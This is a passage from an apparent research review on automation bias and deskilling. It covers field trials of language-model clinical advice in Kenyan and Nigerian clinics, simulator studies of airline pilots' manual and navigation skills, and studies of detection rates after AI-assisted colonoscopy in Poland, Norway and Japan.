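The improvement is statistically clear, but it was measured in written records. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the benefit may be better documentation. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Among patients who answered a follow-up call eight days after their visit, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study and took part in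 the analysis.

Clinicians at first largely disregarded the warnings. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved, including visits to clinicians without access to the tool, for whom it ran silently and recorded the warnings they would have received. In the first month, this share was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the warnings. Some of those clinicians had little chance to respond, because the system was slow and did not always display warnings.

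Penda fixed the delays, appointed colleagues as coaches and showed clinicians how their own rates of unresolved warnings compared with their peers'. The rate of unresolved warnings then fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Earlier testing had shown that clinicians were uncomfortable changing a plan if the advice arrived after they had explained it to the patient.

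A lower rate of unresolved warnings is good only if the warnings are right. The physicians found a treatment error in 68% of the visits that ended with a red response on treatment, so the clinician may have been right to leave the plan alone in about a third of them. They found one in 34% of the visits that ended in green. The tool identified problems better than chance, but a clinician who took green to mean that the treatment was correct would often have been wrong.

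The silent recordings could be used to test for omission errors, much like the trial design suggested for mammography. Researchers could take visits in which the tool's first response wrongly showed no problem and compare how often clinicians corrected the error, depending on whether they had seen the green mark. They would need to allow for the tool's effect on how clinicians wrote their first drafts. Over the study, the share of visits that began with a red response fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group but hardly changed in the other group.

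Staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study. Korom and colleagues found none in which the tool's advice created a new risk. In three cases in the AI group, the tool gave warnings that would probably have prevented or reduced harm if the clinician had seen and followed them. In one of these, an infant with low oxygen levels died, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw the warnings. In three other cases, the tool failed to suggest a safer alternative, for example when a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy. These could be omission errors, but nothing shows that the clinicians relied on the tool to flag the problem.

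A larger review of the tool's previous version, by a team that included Penda staff, found more unsafe advice than Penda's first audit, which covered 100 cases and rated none of the advice harmful. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) report that physicians who reviewed 1,469 records from 2024 found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8%. At that rate, Penda's audit would have had about a one in 3,000 chance of finding no harmful advice, so the reviewers must have used different standards or seen different kinds of case. Clinicians left their notes unchanged after 62% of the consultations.

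### Do clinicians filter out the bad advice?

Two field studies published in 2026 recorded what clinicians did with individual pieces of advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI Consult that enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher.

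An expert panel examined 1,000 of the tool's red warnings. It judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. In 72% of cases, the panel considered the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

At least 634 of those 716 unjustified decisions involved advice that the panel considered safe, because only 82 of the 1,000 warnings were neutral or unsafe. Clinicians therefore neglected good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. This does not show that clinicians are good at spotting bad advice. Only 42 warnings were unsafe, so even an exact count of how many clinicians followed would give an imprecise rate. If they had followed half, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 35% to 65%.

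*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger amount of questionable advice. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers saw 660 patients. The workers wrote a care plan for each patient, received a language model's comments on it and could then revise it. A physician independently examined and treated each patient, so nobody carried out the health workers' plans.

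The model made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. About 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have taken it further away, and the direction of the rest was unclear. The health workers followed 34% of the recommendations overall. The table, calculated from the published averages, shows how well they chose which recommendations to follow.

| Recommendations followed | All | Prescriptions | Laboratory tests | Advice to patients |
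|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those that moved the plan towards the physician's | 37% | 52% | 48% | 34% |
| Those that moved the plan away from the physician's | 34% | 35% | 45% | 11% |

The health workers rejected most of the model's recommendations but hardly distinguished good ones from bad, except on prescriptions and advice to patients. They had already written their own plans, so when they adopted a bad recommendation, the model's comments were very probably the reason. This is close to a direct observation of commission errors with real patients. The researchers had even trained the health workers to regard the recommendations as potentially flawed, but the health workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, perhaps partly because the form required them to explain the error.

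However, disagreeing with the physician is not the same as being wrong. Abaluck and colleagues also used another language model to classify the recommendations and decide whether the health workers had followed them. Because the plans had no consequences, the health workers may have accepted or rejected advice more casually than in ordinary practice. They said they would have referred 77% of these patients to a physician.

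The Nigerian study also gives a reason to be careful with the error rates from Nairobi. Academic physicians who read the notes of 59 selected patients found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had examined the same patients found a drop of only 4 points, which was not significant. Language models may improve the record of a visit more than they improve the decisions.

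Tao and colleagues (2026) provide weaker evidence in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial of a pre-consultation chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The researchers took this as compelling evidence that physicians had not simply adopted the chatbot's content. But copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot mostly wrote what physicians would have written anyway, and a few copied errors would hardly affect the overall comparison.

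### How overrides and automation bias can coexist

Clinicians who override most alerts can still show automation bias, just as pilots who disregard many collision warnings might still obey a false one. The override rate covers all alerts, but automation bias occurs only when an alert is wrong or missing, and it depends on what the clinician would have done without the system. The invented figures below illustrate this.

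| Invented figures | Prescriptions | Cancelled without the system | Cancelled with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, but the system gives an alert | 900 | 9 (1%) | 45 (5%) |
| Dangerous, and the system gives an alert | 100 | 50 (50%) | 80 (80%) |
| Dangerous, but the system gives no alert | 50 | 25 (50%) | 15 (30%) |

With the system, prescribers cancel 125 of the 1,000 prescriptions that trigger an alert, so they override 87.5% of alerts. But they make 36 commission errors, cancelling safe prescriptions they would otherwise have kept, and ten omission errors, letting through dangerous ones they would have caught on their own. The system still prevents a net 20 dangerous prescriptions. An auditor who saw only the override rate would conclude that prescribers ignore the system.

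This removes the logical conflict but does not explain why the students followed 64% of false alerts while practising clinicians override so many. One likely reason is that the students had heard that the alerts were highly accurate, and each saw only six. Clinicians who have seen hundreds of unnecessary alerts may respond less to all of them, which would be the cry-wolf effect again.

Obeying the alerts was also easier for the students, who were entering other people's requests and could drop a medicine with one click. A doctor has usually chosen the drug for a reason and must find an alternative, perhaps after telling the patient what to expect. A suggested diagnosis could be easier to accept than an alert that means reversing a decision, because it may reach clinicians before they have made up their minds. Sánchez adds that the fluent, confident language of generative models may strengthen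 automation bias, but found no study that had tested this directly.

Time pressure could increase both overrides and omission errors. A clinician with a full waiting room may dismiss an alert without reading it, and may also not check a prescription that triggered no alert. The students had a drug reference one click away and no patients waiting, yet many still followed false alerts. Easy checking is therefore not enough on its own to prevent errors, though it may matter more to clinicians who have learned to doubt the system.

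Whether a clinic should try to reduce overrides depends on the quality of the advice. The Kenyan trial had about 22 safe warnings for every unsafe one, so persuading clinicians to follow more of them would probably do more good than harm. The Nigerian study had only about three helpful recommendations for every two that led away from the physician's plan, so health workers who followed all of them would have adopted many more bad recommendations along with the good ones.

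## Performance after automated help is withdrawn

Following good automated advice for years may make people worse at working without it. Researchers call the loss of a skill through disuse "deskilling". In the experiments behind the lumberjack effect, people usually went back to manual work after at most a few hours of automation, whereas pilots and doctors may use automation for much of a career before they have to do without it.

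In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, stopped their flying for four months and tested them again. Hand-eye skills, such as reading the instruments and moving the controls, survived well if the pilots had learned them thoroughly. Cognitive skills, such as recalling procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position, deteriorated significantly. Airline pilots don't stop flying in this way, though. They watch the automation fly the aircraft, which might be enough to keep their skills fresh.

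### Hand-flying and navigation in a Boeing 747

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours. The pilots volunteered to fly a NASA simulator with a co-pilot who did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

To test hand-flying, Casner and colleagues left the route in the flight management computer. Pilots flew an arrival with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director (a display that shows which way to steer), and by hand without one. Only two of the 16 pilots said they ever practised without a flight director. The pilots missed a course, speed or altitude target on 5 of 144 occasions with the autopilot, 16 with the flight director and 13 without it. The researchers found no significant effect of automation, although a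 study of 16 pilots could easily fail to detect one.

Pilots had more trouble during a go-around, a busy phase of flight. They strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed on 12 of 32 occasions without the flight director, compared with 2 of 32 with it. (These figures come from the article's table. Its text reverses the two conditions, apparently by mistake.) Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact.

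Navigation was much worse. The researchers took away the flight management computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All 16 had learned to do this in training but no longer practised it. Only one finished without making any of the errors below.

| Navigating without the computer | Errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning the beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Keeping to an assigned altitude | 5 of 32 assignments |
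| Setting the final approach course | 4 of 16 pilots |
| Identifying the point for abandoning the landing | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 pilots |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 pilots |

The pilots still knew how to work the radio equipment. They had trouble consulting the chart, working out where they were and deciding what to do next, tasks the computer normally makes easier. Four pilots failed to begin a descent after reading the new altitude aloud. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of all this mentally is "flat-out intellectual work".

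Fault diagnosis was also weak. The researchers disabled the automatic alerts and then introduced a wrong altimeter reading, a wrong heading and a fault that made every airspeed reading wrong. Nearly all the pilots said aloud that something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet off altitude, and only nine correctly diagnosed the heading fault. All but one followed the wrong airspeed until the stall warning went off, and half the pilots set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling indications in training did no better, perhaps because training covers only a few familiar failures.

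The pattern matches the 1971 result, but Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group of pilots who usually fly without automation. The study therefore measured how well the pilots performed but not how much skill they had lost. Some of them may never have been good at diagnosing faults.

Casner and colleagues suspect that pilots lose cognitive skills when they stop following what the automation is doing. Roughly every two minutes, they asked pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). But with only 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation with navigation errors runs from about 0.1 to 0.8. Easily distracted pilots might also make more errors during the study without having lost any skill.

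### Pilots with different amounts of recent practice

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, compared short-haul pilots, who had made 16 or 17 landings each in the previous 30 days, with long-haul pilots, who had made two to four. A European airline selected the 126 pilots at random, which avoided the risk that only confident pilots would volunteer. Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018), in *Stirring the Pot*, describe the test, a simulated approach to Munich in gusty wind and low cloud. The autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown.

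Long-haul pilots followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots. Haslbeck and Hoermann could separate recent practice from time since training because the short-haul captains had left flight school an average of 18 years earlier, compared with 12 for the long-haul first officers. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than either time since flight school or total flight hours.

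*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, an earlier report from the same project by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. The captains typically deviated more than twice as far from the intended path as the first officers, both sideways and vertically. Seven captains and two first officers exceeded the limits for keeping a licence, although a difference of that size in so few pilots could be due to chance (p = 0.07 by Fisher's exact test).

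These results are compatible with Casner and colleagues' more favourable conclusion about hand-flying, because they counted only large errors, and pilots may become less precise long before they become unsafe.

The long-haul pilots flew a simulated Airbus A340 and the short-haul pilots an A320, which weighs less than a quarter as much. The researchers argue that Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but the aircraft could still explain some of the difference between the groups. The pilots also differed in how much they practiced rather than in how much automation they used. Both groups fly highly automated aircraft, and long-haul pilots would make few landings even without an autopilot. A 1995 simulator study by Veillette, cited in the earlier report, comes closer to testing automation itself, and found that pilots accustomed to automated aircraft deviated more when flying by hand.

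Field evidence on hand-flying is scarce. In *The Manual Flight Skill of Modern Airline Pilots*, Puentes compared ASRS reports of hand-flown, unstabilised approaches in traditional and highly automated aircraft and found no significant difference. This comparison, like Wilson and Funk's, covers reports rather than flights, so it is weak evidence against a loss of skill.

### Unaided colonoscopies in Poland

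In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations that find at least one. AI can now mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres were taking part in a trial that switched the AI on for some days and off for others, so the same 19 doctors worked both with and without it. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced, leaving out each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction.

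Doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) before the change and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower (odds ratio 0.69, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not change.

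A before-and-after comparison like this one cannot separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes made at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Their diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Doctors were not necessarily busier, since the new patients may have replaced screening patients, but the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking for adenomas. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the doctors' skill had not changed. The statistical adjustment may not have removed this problem, because it grouped patients' ages only as under 60 or 60 and older, and the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of patients.

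Results from the days with AI add to the doubt. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, fewer than before they had AI, although this difference could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because doctors in the unaided group had become worse at finding adenomas. But a change in patients would also have lowered detection, both with and without AI.

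The fall varied greatly between centres.

| Unaided examinations that found an adenoma | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 1 | 58 of 197 (29%) | 33 of 157 (21%) |
| Centre 2 | 43 of 198 (22%) | 23 of 110 (21%) |
| Centre 3 | 79 of 199 (40%) | 53 of 192 (28%) |
| Centre 4 | 46 of 201 (23%) | 36 of 189 (19%) |

(The right-hand column is calculated from the published totals.)

Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Each centre also contributed almost exactly 200 examinations (left-hand column). The methods state that the study included every eligible examination, but such similar totals would then be a remarkable coincidence. If the centres stopped at about 200, the way they chose those cases could have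 affected the result.

### Criticisms and replies

Other researchers responded quickly. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Sánchez suggests seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the fall but interpret it differently. They argue that doctors who have AI may put less effort into spotting growths and more into other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall, and that this shift need not be harmful. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. Their explanation is possible, but the study did not measure where the doctors directed their attention.

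In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov raised sessile serrated lesions, growths that look different from ordinary adenomas. The study had not counted them in its detection rate. Budzyń and two co-authors agreed in their reply that the loss of skill might be greater for these lesions. They called their work "hypothesis-generating" and said that only rigorous trials could establish whether the effect was real.

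### Contrary results from Norway and Japan

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis.

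| Examinations that found such a polyp | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was withdrawn. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after withdrawal than before the AI was introduced, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. A fall as large as the Polish estimate is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The inexperienced doctors gained over a year of experience between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

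Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. They suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors no longer have AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports no decline in unaided detection over three years at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its rooms. Doctors there also moved between aided and unaided work, so the Norwegian explanation does not account for the difference from Poland. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called the result reassuring but noted that the research team included developers of the software.

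Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), questioned the Japanese result because doctors had found more advanced growths without AI, including 31 invasive cancers compared with 16 with AI. They suggested that AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. The researchers replied in *Reply to Henry and East* that unmeasured differences between patients were a likelier cause. If so, the two groups of patients were less alike than the matching implied, which would also weaken the evidence that doctors kept their skills.

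### Lack of practice or a change in attention

The Polish doctors differ from Haslbeck and Hoermann's pilots, whom Budzyń and colleagues' reply cites as an example of a similar effect. Long-haul pilots do worse in the simulator when they have had little recent practice, but the doctors had plenty, with 648 unaided examinations in the three months after AI arrived. They also had almost 28 years of experience on average, so a real loss of skill within three months would be surprising. If AI did cause the fall, a likelier reason is that the doctors searched less carefully on days without it, which would be closer to complacency than to forgetting.

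The aviation evidence points to a plausible cause but comes from simulators, and the Polish evidence, though it comes from real patients, does not establish a cause. A randomised withdrawal study could address both problems. It would assign doctors, rather than patients or days, to work with or without AI for perhaps a year, after which all of them would work without it. Researchers would need to measure each doctor's unaided detection before the study, immediately after withdrawal and again some weeks later. The last measurement would help distinguish a change in habits of attention, which should soon reverse, from a loss of skill, which should last.

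Detection rates also depend on how many growths patients have. The miss rate is a better measure, and researchers can obtain it by having a second doctor immediately repeat some of the examinations. They would also need to record inspection time, the reason for each examination, the number of unaided examinations each doctor did, and detection of advanced and serrated growths.

Such a study would need about 820 unaided examinations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%. If each doctor did 100 examinations and 2% of the variation in detection came from differences between doctors, that number would roughly triple. Detecting a fall half as large would require about four times as many examinations.

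*Colonoscopy training with or without artificial intelligence for endoscopy residents*, listed on FindATrial, describes a smaller Greek trial that is under way. It randomly assigns ten trainees to learn with or without AI, later switches each group to the other condition, and measures how many adenomas they miss. The trial can test whether AI hinders learning, but it can't show much about the loss of established skill, because trainees have little of it yet.

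Airlines could run a comparable experiment on practice. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend letting long-haul pilots fly some short-haul routes. If an airline chose those pilots at random and later tested them in the same type of simulator as their long-haul colleagues, any difference in performance could no longer be due to the aircraft. The test should include navigation and fault diagnosis, because extra landings might improve hand-flying without improving those skills.
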